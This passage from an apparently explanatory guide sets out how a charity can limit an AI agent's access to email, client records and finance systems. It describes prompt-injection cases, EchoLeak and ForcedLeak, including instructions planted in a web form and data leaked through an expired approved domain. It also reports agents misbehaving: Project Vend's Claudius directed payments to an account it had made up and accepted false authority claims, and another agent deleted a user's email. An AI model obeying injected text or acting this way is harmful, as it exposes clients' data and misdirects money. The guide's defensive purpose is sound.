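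Meta illustrates the rule with an invented assistant called Email-Bot, which receives a spam message containing instructions to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three properties stops the attack, but for the charity's mailbox it matters a great deal which one is removed.

| What the charity removes | How it does so | What it loses, and what risk remains |
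|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | The agent opens email only from staff and a few partner organisations | The agent can't help with enquiries, and an attacker could still write from a partner's hijacked account |
| Private data | The agent sorts new enquiries without access to older mail or client records | The agent can't answer questions about a case, and the new enquiries are themselves private |
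| The way out | The agent saves drafts, and a caseworker sends them | Staff spend time on every reply, and a caseworker may send a bad draft |

The agent's job is to help answer strangers' emails, so the charity can't keep those emails away from it. The charity can reduce, but not eliminate, the private data the agent can access. Most of the protection therefore has to come from preventing the agent from sending that data outside the charity.

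Splitting the work between sessions also helps. In one session, the agent could read a new email and record only the client's reference number and a category from a fixed list, such as "change of appointment". In a separate session, which never receives the email, it could look up the client and prepare a standard reply. A hostile sentence in the email could still cause the wrong choice of client or category, but it couldn't reach the session that has access to the records. This works only if the reading session can't pass on free text, because a summary in the agent's own words might repeat the hostile sentence.

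Meta also allows an agent to switch configurations during a session, provided the switch prevents hostile text from causing the agent to send private data out. An agent might research a benefits rule on the web without access to client records, then permanently lose web access before it opens a client's file. Any hostile text it picked up on the web would still be in the session, but the agent would have no way to send the file out.

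Meta sets out the rule's limits. It doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, false statements in its answers, or harm from excessive permissions. It can also fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it, and it suits background work poorly because nobody is there to approve actions. Neither Willison nor Meta measured how many attacks the approach prevents. They rely on a logical argument, which is strong for data theft because an agent with no way to send data out can't leak it, however badly the model behaves. In practice, it is difficult to find every route by which data could leave.

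### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 the firm Aim Security reported a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An attacker could email a user hidden instructions that could make Copilot leak material from the organisation's emails, spreadsheets or chats without the user clicking on anything, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*.

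Fortune (2025) reports that Copilot had a protection meant to ensure that users could open only their own files. The attacker didn't need an account to get round it, because Copilot already had the user's access and an outsider's email could direct how Copilot used that access, making it a confused deputy.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, SecurityWeek reports. The company told Fortune that no customers were affected. That is the supplier's assurance, although none of the three outlets reports a theft. The full fix came five months after Aim reported the flaw, according to The Decoder, and the public learned of it only afterwards. A charity using Copilot in those months could not have known about the flaw or repaired it, but it could control how much material Copilot could search.

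### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, shows that hostile text can reach an agent through client records too. Agentforce is a platform for agents that work with Salesforce's customer databases, which some charities use for donors and clients. Noma Security found that an attacker could put instructions in a Web-to-Lead form, a public form whose answers go straight into the database. An agent that later read the entry could follow them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 and reports that attackers could have used it to steal customer data.

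Salesforce had limited the websites from which a page could load images, which should have blocked one way for data to leak out. The control was reasonable, but nobody had kept the list of approved sites up to date, and it still included an expired domain. Willison explains in a later post that Noma's researchers registered that domain and showed that customer data arrived in their server's logs.

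Salesforce took back the expired domain, corrected the list, and added a feature called Trusted URLs that stops its agents from sending output to web addresses outside an approved list. These fixes were in place by 8 September 2025, and the flaw became public on 25 September, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Hackread also reports that customers were advised to check their existing entries for unusual submissions. That check matters because a planted instruction can sit in a record for months until an agent opens it.

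The example charity might have a "request a callback" form on its website and a message box on its donation page, both of which let strangers add text to its records. The charity should treat text from any free-text field the public can fill in as it treats an incoming email, however old the text is. It also needs a named person to review the list of websites its agent may contact, even if the list has only three entries.

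### What Google and Microsoft permit an agent to do with mail

The charity can block the most direct route for data to leave by letting its agent draft email but not send it. Whether a mail permission alone can enforce this depends on the supplier. Google and Microsoft both publish the permissions, called scopes, that an outside program can request.

| Supplier and scope | What it permits | Can the program send? |
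|---|---|---|
| Google, gmail.metadata | View labels and headers, but not the text of messages | No |
| Google, gmail.readonly | View all messages and settings | No |
| Google, gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send email | Yes |
| Google, gmail.modify | Read, compose and send, without immediate permanent deletion | Yes |
| Google, gmail.send | Send email | Yes |
| Microsoft, Mail.ReadWrite | Create, read, update and delete email | No |
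| Microsoft, Mail.Send | Send email, with a copy saved in Sent Items | Yes |

Gmail has no permission scope that covers only drafts. The gmail.compose scope, which lets a program create drafts, also lets it send them, according to Google's instructions for sending drafts. An agent told only to draft emails will therefore hold a token that can send them, unless the charity puts something between the agent and Gmail.

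One solution is a connector that hides the token from the agent and lets the agent create drafts but not send them. The charity then has to make sure that the agent has no other route to Gmail, such as a browser in which a caseworker is still logged in. A thief who stole the token from the connector could still send email with it. The charity could avoid that risk by giving the agent only gmail.readonly, which doesn't allow sending, and having it save suggested replies in a separate document for caseworkers to copy, though this takes longer.

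Microsoft has separate permissions for drafting and sending email. According to its developer documentation, creating a draft requires Mail.ReadWrite and sending an existing draft requires Mail.Send, so a charity can grant Mail.ReadWrite without granting Mail.Send. The software company Unique designed its Outlook connector this way. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* explains that the connector only creates drafts and leaves sending as "a deliberate user action in Outlook".

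However, Mail.ReadWrite also permits deletion, so with Microsoft the charity needs a connector that leaves out the delete operation. Deletion is a realistic risk even without an attacker. In February 2026 a researcher at Meta reported that an AI agent had deleted email from her inbox. Meta's Rule of Two would not have prevented this, because it isn't meant to stop an agent's own mistakes. On Gmail, an agent with gmail.modify can't bypass the trash, so staff have some time to notice and restore the messages.

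An agent with Mail.ReadWrite may also be able to rewrite email that has already arrived. Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) states that from 31 December 2026 a program will need a separate permission, approved by an administrator, to alter the subject, body or recipients of any message that isn't a draft. The charity should not give its agent this permission. A client's email may be the only proof that she asked for help before a deadline, and an agent that drafts replies has no reason to change it.

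### Which mailboxes and how much mail

These scopes set which operations the agent can perform, and a charity must separately limit which mailboxes they apply to. Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite permission has a delegated form, in which the program acts for a signed-in user, and an application form, in which it acts without one. The application form can reach every mailbox in the organisation unless an administrator restricts it to named mailboxes. Without that restriction, an agent meant for enquiries could also read the director's correspondence about a staff grievance.

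A safer arrangement is to give the agent its own account with access only to the enquiries mailbox, using Microsoft's delegated permission for shared mail. Google offers some narrower scopes for add-ons, which are small programs inside Gmail. One lets the add-on view messages only while it is running, but the corresponding scope for replies covers both drafting and sending.

None of the scopes in the table limits an agent to recent mail. Suppose the enquiries mailbox receives 40 emails on each of 250 working days a year, so that it holds 50,000 messages after five years. If the charity moves everything older than 60 working days to an archive that the agent can't open, the agent can read only 2,400 of them, less than 5%. It rarely needs a four-year-old enquiry to answer a new one, and staff can still search the archive.

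The agent shouldn't be able to change mailbox settings either. Google's gmail.settings.basic scope covers filters, which sort incoming mail automatically and keep working after staff have stopped the agent that created them. If an agent wrongly set up a filter that hid one client's messages, her new emails would still be hidden after the agent was stopped, and the log would show no further actions by the agent.

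### How well the defences work

Some products scan incoming text for injections before an agent reads it. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of them and says that catching 95% of attacks would be a failure by the standards of web security. That rate is inadequate because email costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

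The table applies this formula to Willison's example and to two of the AgentDojo results from Shi and colleagues' tests of Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a policy.

| Defence | Success per attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that catches 95% of attacks | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with no added defence | 6.8% | 76% | More than 99% |
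| Claude Sonnet 4 with Progent | 0.5% | 10% | 39% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the figures are only a guide. A filter that recognises one hostile email will probably stop 99 copies of it, but an attacker who changes the wording after each failure could do better than the formula predicts. The figures also cover only what happens once someone attacks, not how often anyone attacks a small charity. Even so, they show why a low attack success rate on a benchmark isn't enough to justify giving an agent both the client database and a way to send email.

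CaMeL, a research design, fixes an agent's steps before it reads any untrusted text. Suppose a caseworker asks the agent to reply to a client's latest email with the date of the client's next appointment. One model receives only this request and writes a plan to find the email, look up the appointment and save a draft to the client's address. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts whatever the plan needs. A hostile sentence in the email can't add a step, because the plan was complete before the second model read the email. It might still corrupt a detail, for example by causing the second model to extract the wrong question.

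The approach is less suitable when the email determines what the agent should do. If the caseworker says "deal with whatever she's asking for", nobody can write the plan without reading the email. Willison thinks protective designs like this help developers who build agents, but not users who connect tools themselves. He advises those users to avoid the dangerous combination altogether.

Neither EchoLeak nor ForcedLeak is known to have harmed a customer, so this advice may seem too strict. Willison lists 14 earlier cases of the same kind of flaw, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and others, between April 2023 and February 2025. Suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which left the model as open to hostile instructions as before. The list is good evidence that such flaws keep appearing in well-funded products,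 but weak evidence about actual losses, because researchers found many of the flaws before any known attacker did. The strongest reason for a charity to be cautious is that suppliers can repair only their own products, and nobody outside the charity will notice if it has connected three safe tools in an unsafe way.

### Limits on client and donor records

The charity can limit access to its 4,000 client records by record, by field and by volume.

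A record-level limit restricts the agent to the clients of the person it is working for. If a caseworker has 60 open cases, her agent should be able to open only those 60 records. An injected instruction in one of her emails could then affect at most 1.5% of the charity's clients. Some records should be closed to the agent completely, such as those of clients who have left a violent partner.

Field-level limits restrict which parts of a record the agent can see. To confirm an appointment, the agent needs the client's name, email address and appointment time, but not the case notes. The notes are the most revealing part of the file, and their free text is hard to check for hostile instructions. Donor records need field-level limits too, as in the thank-you letter task.

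A volume limit caps how many records the agent can open in a given time. It should count records, not calls, because one search may return a hundred records. At that rate, someone with unlimited access could copy all 4,000 client records in 40 calls. At one record per second, it would take 67 minutes. If the database allows the agent 100 records a day and nobody notices a theft for three days, the thief could copy 300 records instead of 4,000. The cap should be set in the database itself if the supplier allows it, because a thief with a stolen token can bypass a cap in the connector.

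In August 2025, attackers stole tokens from Drift, a website chat tool owned by the software company Salesloft, and used them to take data from the Salesforce databases that customers had connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce then cancelled the tokens. The attackers needed no prompt injection, so a filter for hostile text would not have prevented the theft. A narrow scope and a daily cap can limit what a thief takes before someone cancels a token.

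The charity should also block the agent from using bulk export, the function that saves the whole database as a file. Staff sometimes need it, for example when moving to a new system, but they can run the export themselves. An agent asked how many clients had housing problems last year needs only a total, which the database can calculate without showing it any records.

### Masked copies

For analysis that needs more than totals, the charity can make a masked copy of its records. It replaces each name with a code, each date of birth with an age band and each postcode with a wider district, and it leaves out the case notes. The charity keeps the table that links codes to names where the agent can't reach it. The agent can then look for patterns across several years, and a leak would disclose much less about any individual.

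Masking doesn't make people anonymous. If only one client in a district is over 80 and has six children, a neighbour could recognise her without a name. The charity can merge small groups before making the copy, for example by combining age bands until every group has at least ten people. Case notes are much harder to mask because they may identify someone through an ordinary detail, such as "the head teacher at her son's school". Leaving the notes out of the copy is safer than searching them for names to remove.

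Staff can also use a masked copy to try out a new agent. They can see how it handles realistic records before deciding whether it should have access to real ones, and any mistake affects only the copy.

### Search tools and files shared too widely

Many office agents answer questions using a search index, a catalogue of the text in an organisation's files that software builds in advance. The index makes it quick to find documents that nobody remembers, as well as documents that should never have been open to everyone.

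Suppose a manager saved a spreadsheet of staff sickness absence in 2022 and shared it with the whole charity by mistake. It was named "Book3" and kept in an old project folder, so no one opened it. A volunteer now asks the agent why the advice line closed early one Thursday, and the agent finds the spreadsheet and replies that a particular adviser was having chemotherapy. The agent hasn't broken any access rule, because the volunteer already had permission to open the file, which had stayed private only because it was hard to find.

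The best fix is to correct the sharing before switching on the search. In an afternoon or two, someone at a charity with 15 staff can list every folder open to all staff and restrict the ones that shouldn't be. Until then, the charity can limit the index to a few folders it has checked, such as policies, leaflets and training material.

It is also worth asking the supplier whether the search tool checks a user's permissions at the time of each search or relies on permissions it copied when it built the index. Copied permissions can become outdated, as the procurement agent's did. The supplier should also be able to say how soon the index drops a deleted file. If a charity deletes a client's record at her request, the deletion is incomplete until the record's contents stop appearing in search results.

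### What exposure means for the people in the records

In 2026, a cyberattack caused a data breach at the World Food Programme, the United Nations food aid agency. AI did not cause the breach, so it isn't evidence of how agents behave, but it shows why an organisation that helps people in difficulty should set limits according to the harm to those people as well as to itself.

People who depend on aid often can't refuse to give their details, because they may go without help if they do. They also can't easily change what a breach reveals. A donor whose card number leaks can get a new card in a few days, but if a hostile relative or an armed group learns someone's family circumstances or whereabouts, even a prompt breach notice can't make that information secret again.

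The example charity holds far less data, but some of its clients face similar dangers. A leaked list of names and addresses could be the worst leak the charity ever has, even without bank details, if one of the addresses belongs to a woman hiding from a former partner. How sensitive a field is therefore depends on whose record it belongs to, and caseworkers are best placed to judge that.

### Permissions for the example charity

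The scoring method in the previous section allowed the agent to correct a donor's postcode without approval, provided that the database kept the old one. Updating a client's address from an email needs a stricter rule. The agent reads a stranger's text, has access to private records and makes a change, so the task has all three of Meta's properties. Someone could also commit ordinary fraud by pretending to be the client and asking the charity to send her letters elsewhere. A caseworker should therefore compare the old and new addresses before the change takes effect and, if there is any doubt, phone the client on the number already in her record.

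When the AI drafts a reply, the connector should fill in the recipient's address from the client record and warn the caseworker if it differs from the address on the incoming email. Drafts should be in plain text, without images, and should link only to websites on the charity's approved list. These rules block less obvious ways for data to leave the charity that a ban on sending would miss.

The permissions below depend on the charity's software supporting each limit. If it doesn't support one, the charity should withhold the access in that row or give the agent a separate file with only the permitted details.

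| Material | The agent may | A person must | The agent cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries from the last 60 working days | Read and sort them, and save plain-text drafts | Check and send each reply | Send, forward or delete email, alter received messages, or change settings |
| Older enquiries and staff mailboxes | Do nothing | Search them without the agent | Open them |
| Client contact details and appointments | Read them for the requesting caseworker's clients, up to 100 records a day in total | Approve any change that comes from an email or web form | Open protected records, delete records or export them |
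| Case notes | Do nothing by default | Open one client's notes to the agent for one task, in a session with no outside email or web access | Search notes across clients |
| Donor records | Read last month's names, addresses and gifts, and correct postcodes with the old ones kept | Approve the removal of a duplicate | See bank details or notes of conversations, or export the file |
| Masked copy for reports | Analyse it | Check results before the charity publishes them | Open the table that links codes to names |
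| Shared files | Search folders that staff have checked | Approve each new folder | Search the whole drive |

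## How can it work in finance systems without moving money on its own?

Most of the work of paying a bill happens before any money moves. Someone opens the invoice, checks it against the order, decides which budget should cover it and types the details into the accounting package. An agent can do nearly all of this without any power to pay. Withholding that power matters because bank transfers are difficult to recall after an error or fraud, according to *Internal financial controls for charities*, a guide from the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales.

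### Why one agent should not complete a payment

Before a charity pays a supplier, someone has to decide that the supplier is genuine, that the charity owes the money, and that the bank should release the payment. Segregation of duties gives these decisions to different people. An employee who invents a supplier then needs a colleague to approve the invoice. A colleague may also notice if someone misreads a figure.

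An agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments removes this protection, which forces a human fraudster to deceive or recruit a second person. PYMNTS, a payments news site, argues that giving an agent this authority is a bigger risk than invented figures. Suppose the agent follows an instruction hidden in an invoice. It adds the attacker as a supplier, approves the bill and pays it, and the log looks legitimate, as in the six agencies' procurement scenario.

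Giving one party control of a whole payment was a problem before AI. Graduate School USA's *Strengthening Compliance* describes an audit of an organisation whose finance system technically met every regulatory requirement, although one member of staff controlled purchasing, invoice approval and payment. A small charity can give an agent the same control by accident. If staff connect the agent under the finance officer's bank login and later add the director's, it can create a payment with one login and authorise it with the other, and the bank will record the two steps as done by different people.

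It is less clear whether an agent can count as one of the two people. If it prepares a payment and the finance officer authorises it, only one human has looked at it. The Charity Commission wants more than one person involved in every financial transaction, so the example charity should treat the agent's preparation as clerical work and still have the finance officer approve the bill and the director authorise the payment at the bank.

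*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) adds another separation by recommending that whoever can configure an AI system should not also approve its output. It comes from COSO, a committee of five US accounting and audit bodies whose general framework for internal control is widely used. Without this separation, a finance officer could raise the amount below which bills skip the director's review, and so remove the check on her own work.

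### How several agents can defeat the rule together

Giving each duty to a different agent doesn't solve the problem. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company with agents in its sales, accounting, purchasing and staff systems. When a deal closed, one agent recorded the revenue before the costs of outside services were fully visible. Another agent bought those services, and a third updated the sales staff's commission. None of the agents had conflicting access, and every access review passed.

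After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the profit left after outside costs. Each system's controls covered only the work inside that system, and no person reviewed the economics of a whole deal. Acciarri and Sullivan, who work for PwC, a consultancy that sells advice on such controls, don't name the company or say whether the example is real. It shows how the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

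The example charity could build a smaller version from three ordinary settings. Its agent adds new suppliers when their first invoice arrives. The accounting package's own assistant approves any bill under £500 from a supplier on file, and a payment add-on pays all approved bills on Fridays. A stranger who emails an invoice for £480 on Tuesday would be paid that Friday, even though no single program can both approve and pay a bill.

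Staff can look for such a chain by following one made-up bill from the mailbox to the bank and writing down who or what makes each decision. If no person makes any of the decisions, the charity has no segregation of duties. Acciarri and Sullivan also recommend giving each transaction one identifier that every system records, so that an auditor can trace it from start to finish. The charity could use the bill number from its accounting package.

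### Five kinds of finance work

The charity can divide its finance work into five kinds and give the agent only the first three.

| Kind of work | Access it needs | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | View invoices, ledgers and bank transactions | The agent |
| Coding and matching | Assign a bill to a budget and fund, and link it to its order and delivery note | The agent, with staff handling anything that doesn't match |
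| Preparing | Draft a bill from a supplier already on file | The agent |
| Approving | Mark a bill as payable, add a supplier, or change a supplier's bank details | The finance officer, with the director confirming any change to a supplier |
| Releasing | Authorise the payment at the bank | The director |

Accounting packages don't always divide their permissions this way. A role that lets a user enter bills may also let them edit suppliers, so the charity should log in with the agent's role and try to change a supplier's account number. If the change goes through, the agent can instead put its draft entries in a spreadsheet for the finance officer to import.

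Some entries are safe enough for the agent to post without review. Posting records a transaction in the books and moves no money. In one of COSO's examples, an agent matches records and posts a match only when its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person with enough context to decide. Any change to the threshold needs more than one approver, and staff check a sample of entries afterwards.

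A confidence figure means little until staff have tested it. Suppose the finance officer gives the agent 200 old bank transactions that she has already matched. It reports at least 95% confidence on 150 of them and gets three of those wrong, an error rate of 2%. If it later posts 300 such matches a month, she should expect about six to be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for stationery, but she might want to review every entry charged to a grant.

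### Reading the bank account without being able to pay from it

UK open banking separates account information services, which let an outside program read balances and transactions, from payment initiation services, which let it start a payment. The agent needs only read access to match bills with bank entries.

The charity has to check both the bank connection and the accounting package, because even if the bank connection is read-only, the package may have its own "pay bills" button that uses a separate connection. Bank data is also sensitive, since it may show which clients received hardship payments. Anyone who sends the charity £1 can write a payment reference that the agent will later read, so the agent's software should treat references as untrusted text.

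Many accounting packages can produce a batch payment file, a list of payments that someone uploads to the bank. The Charity Commission says nobody should be able to edit this file between its creation and the upload. An agent that can write to the folder where the charity saves the file could change an account number after the finance officer has approved the batch. The package should save the file somewhere the agent can't reach.

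The bank can add its own limits. For example, the Charity Commission suggests allowing payments only into previously authorised accounts. The list of authorised accounts has to contain account numbers as well as supplier names, because a criminal can easily copy a name. This limit makes theft much harder, but it won't stop the charity from paying a genuine supplier twice.

A cap on each payment also needs a limit on the number of payments. With only a £250 cap, a thief could take £4,800 in 20 payments of £240. The charity should set both limits in the bank or payment service, where the agent has no permission to change them.

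Approval, too, should cover one exact payment. Suppose the finance officer approves £4,800 to a printing firm and the agent then changes the account number. If the system records only that the bill is "approved", it will pay the new account. PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account. The approval system saves these details when a person approves the payment, and the payment system checks them before sending the money. If anything differs, it blocks the payment until someone approves the new version.

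A bound approval should also expire and work only once, or a faulty agent could use it to pay the same bill twice. The approver needs to see the details held in the payment system because the agent's summary could be wrong. A small charity can get much of this without special software if its bank shows the director the payee, account and amount before she authorises the payment in the bank's app.

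### An invoice with changed bank details

A printing firm that the charity has used for years emails an invoice for £4,800. It covers 20,000 leaflets at 20p each, plus £800 of VAT. A line at the bottom says that the firm has changed banks and gives a new account number.

When the agent reads an invoice, it copies the supplier's name, the amount, the order number and the account number. It has no access to the bank's payment functions.

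**Coding and matching.** The agent finds the order and the office manager's note that the leaflets arrived. The quantity and price match, but a false invoice could match too, because a criminal who has broken into the firm's mailbox can copy a real one and change only the account number. A fixed rule in the accounting package then compares the account number with the one on file and puts the bill on hold because they differ. This comparison doesn't need a language model, and ordinary software will give the same answer every time.

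The agent drafts a note for the finance officer that shows the old and new account numbers side by side. It can't edit the supplier's bank details, and it doesn't prepare a payment to either account.

The finance officer phones the firm on the number already in the supplier record. She doesn't reply to the email or use a phone number from the invoice, because the criminal could control both. If the firm hasn't changed banks, she leaves the record alone, reports the attempted fraud and asks for a correct invoice. If it has, she enters the new account number and the director confirms the change against a note of the call.

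**Approving.** The finance officer approves £4,800 to the confirmed account for this bill. Her approval would not cover £4,900 or any other account.

The director checks the payee, account and amount in the bank's app and authorises the payment. The next day, the office manager, who can't authorise payments, compares the bank entry with the order and the delivery note.

If the comparison rule had failed and the agent had drafted a payment to the new account, the bank's allow list would still have blocked it. The phone call is the weak point, because once the finance officer and the director accept a false number, every later check compares the payment with the wrong record. Even so, the charity is far better protected than it would be with an agent that holds all three powers, which could update the record and pay the thief within minutes.

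### Do automated checks stop more fraud than people?

The invoice example uses both an automated comparison and a phone call, but some sellers of payment software suggest that automation is the better defence. PYMNTS's *68% of Finance Leaders Say AI Gives Fraudsters the Upper Hand* summarises a survey of 150 US treasury and finance executives. Among teams whose verification was at least partly automated, 65% said they blocked at least 90% of fraud attempts before losing any money.

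The summary gives no equivalent figure for teams that check by hand, so it doesn't show whether 65% is an improvement. The measure is also doubtful because teams can't count fraud they never noticed. Companies that can afford automated checks may also have more finance staff. PYMNTS produced the study with Bottomline, which sells payment and fraud-prevention software and benefits if readers conclude they need it.

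The survey also doesn't compare an AI agent with a person. "Automated verification" can be as simple as the rule that compares two account numbers. That rule is more reliable than a tired employee reading digits, but it can't establish whether the printing firm changed banks. Only 12% of the executives strongly agreed that their approval controls keep up with the speed and volume of payments, which is a reason to save people's attention for questions that software can't settle.

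### How much could go missing before anyone notices

A charity might still want its agent to pay small bills without approval. The charity can calculate the most it could lose between account checks by multiplying the cap on each payment by the number of payments allowed each day and the number of days between checks. With a cap of £250, 10 payments a day and daily checks, the most it could lose is £2,500.

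| Working days until someone notices | Most the charity could lose | Share of its £900,000 annual income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2,500 | 0.3% |
| 5 | £12,500 | 1.4% |
| 20 | £50,000 | 5.6% |

The Charity Commission recommends comparing the accounts with the bank statements every month, with a second person reviewing the result. Monthly is reasonable when two people authorise each payment, but if an agent pays bills alone, a monthly check leaves £50,000 at risk.

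The check must also be able to find the fault. Reconciliation compares the charity's own records with the bank's, so a payment to a false supplier can pass if both show the same £240 to a cleaning firm. To discover that the firm doesn't exist, the reviewer needs evidence that the agent didn't produce, such as an order signed by a colleague or confirmation from someone who saw the cleaners. Without it, the loss continues past the first reconciliation and the figures in the table are too low.

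A separate account with a small balance gives a firmer limit. If the director moves £1,000 into it each Monday and the account has no overdraft, the agent can't lose more than £1,000 that week, even if the other limits fail. The trustees would have to agree to open it, since the charity has only one bank account.

For this charity, automatic payment isn't worth the risk. If releasing a payment takes two minutes, ten payments a day take 20 minutes, and the director could save much of that time by authorising them in one batch twice a week. A business with thousands of small refunds might reasonably decide otherwise. Having a person release payments doesn't remove all the risk, because people sometimes approve payments they should have refused.

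### How well agents keep books

An agent that can't make payments can still make errors in the books, and these can mislead the trustees and funders. AccountingBench, a test published in 2025 by the New York research group Penrose Labs, had AI models close the books using a year of financial data from a real software company. Closing the books means recording a month's transactions and confirming the balances. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports that the models' balances were within 1% of those produced by human accountants after the first month, but accuracy then declined.

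Bookkeeping makes this kind of decline likely, because each month starts from the previous month's closing balances. If the agent leaves out a £300 bill in January, the error is still there in February, and the agent may add another. By June, the finance officer may be trying to explain a difference made up of a dozen small mistakes, some of which partly cancel out. The models in AccountingBench are now old, but errors can build up this way with any bookkeeper whose mistakes nobody corrects.

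A forced reconciliation makes such errors harder to find. Suppose the ledger shows £41,200 and the bank shows £41,080. The agent should look for the missing £120, which might be a bank charge or a donation entered twice. But if it is told to make the balances agree, it could post £120 to "sundry expenses" or match the difference to an unrelated transaction. Either would hide the error. The charity can prevent this by letting the agent propose matches during reconciliation but not create entries. The £120 should stay on the report until a person explains it.

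In FinBalance, a newer test, models turn source documents into accounting entries and then a balance sheet. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* reports significant gaps between the balance sheets that models produced and those rebuilt from the models' own entries. The charity should therefore take its totals from the accounting package, never from the agent's written summary.

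Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes APEX-Accounting, the most demanding of the 2026 tests. Mercor supplies tests and training data to AI developers, and Ramp sells finance software. More than 40 accounting professionals wrote the test's 160 tasks, which are set at month-end in ten fictional companies. The tasks have an average of 13.7 grading criteria each. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on a typical attempt.

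Mercor then ran every model on every task eight times. The highest share of tasks that any model solved completely at least once was 21.5%, or about 34 of the 160. The highest share that any model solved completely on all eight runs was 2.6%, or about four. For 58% of the tasks, no model produced a complete solution on any run. Seeing an agent close one month's accounts correctly in a demonstration therefore gives a charity little evidence that it will close the next month's correctly.

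A complete solution is a strict standard. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each of 14 independent criteria would meet them all only about 49% of the time, and some of its misses might be trivial. But not all the errors Mercor describes are trivial. Roughly seven in ten failures by the top three models came from faulty reasoning rather than missing information. A model might find a discrepancy early and then leave it out of the final entry. A reviewer can look for this by comparing the agent's notes with what it posted.

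AI models do better on simple accounting tasks than on complex ones. DualEntry, an accounting software company, tested 19 general-purpose models on 101 tasks, and the best scored 77.3%, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. ERP News reports scores above 90% for classifying transactions and creating entries, but markedly lower scores for complex work such as closing the month. These category scores are rough because DualEntry lists only 12 or 13 questions in each category, so a single answer moves a score by about eight percentage points.

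The best evidence for AI in accounting comes from people who use it as a tool. In research by Xie and Choi, reported by MIT Sloan, accountants with AI software closed the month 7.5 days sooner and kept 12% more detailed ledgers. They also moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to work such as quality checks. Together with the test results, this supports letting the agent code bills and draft entries while the finance officer closes the month.

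### When an agent ran a shop

Running a business involves judgement and negotiation as well as bookkeeping. In 2025, Anthropic and the safety testing company Andon Labs had an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

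The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and customers talked it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The same mistake on an invoice would misdirect a client's or donor's payment, so software should insert bank details from a fixed record instead of letting the model write them.

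The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models and better tools. The agent could always see what each item had cost, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic still gave it no payment interface, so that a human would check each purchase.

Anthropic also added a second agent, acting as chief executive, to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same model. In one case, both were ready to agree a fixed price for a later delivery of onions, until an employee told them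 that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

This is the clearest reason not to replace a second person with a second agent. COSO lists comparison between independent AI models as one way to check results, but two copies of the same model aren't independent. The charity could use a different model to flag odd invoices for the finance officer, but it should not count that model's agreement as an approval.

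Claudius was also poor at judging who had authority. An employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted this and, after more confusion, announced that a member of staff had become the real chief executive. Criminals make similar claims when they email a finance officer in the director's name. The list of people who may approve a payment therefore belongs in the payment software, where a persuasive message can't change it.

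Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during Project Vend, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the improvement. The customers were also unusual, since many of them were trying to trick the agent. Most of a charity's suppliers aren't, but a single dishonest supplier could be enough to cause harm.

### What the official guidance asks for

Most of the Charity Commission's guide, last updated in November 2024, applies unchanged to AI agents, though it doesn't mention them. Trustees remain responsible for financial controls even when they delegate the work, and nobody should be able to override those controls. The Commission has recommended dual authorisation for internet banking since at least January 2011, when it published *Practical advice on operating bank accounts*.

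Trustees should review the controls at least once a year, and before or after any significant change in how the charity operates. Connecting an agent to the accounts surely counts as one. The Charity Commission's *Checklist for reviewing your charity's internal financial controls* tells trustees to answer based on what actually happens, not what they expect to happen. For instance, the bank mandate may name two people while one of them uses both logins.

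COSO says organisations should treat AI outputs as claims to validate, and it distinguishes between relying on an AI system and using it for suggestions. If the finance officer approves a match after looking only at the agent's output, she is relying on it, and the organisation needs records of the instructions, settings and model version. If she redoes the matching herself, for all the items or a sample, the organisation may need less evidence about the AI. For a charity with 15 staff, redoing a sample is probably easier than keeping those records.

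One of COSO's cases shows why someone should also check for missing entries. An AI process estimated monthly expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the process recorded no expense for the months between bills. There was no wrong invoice to catch, and staff found the gap only when they investigated an unexpected difference at the end of the month. COSO's guidance is based on professional judgement and short illustrative cases, and it doesn't measure how many errors its controls prevent.

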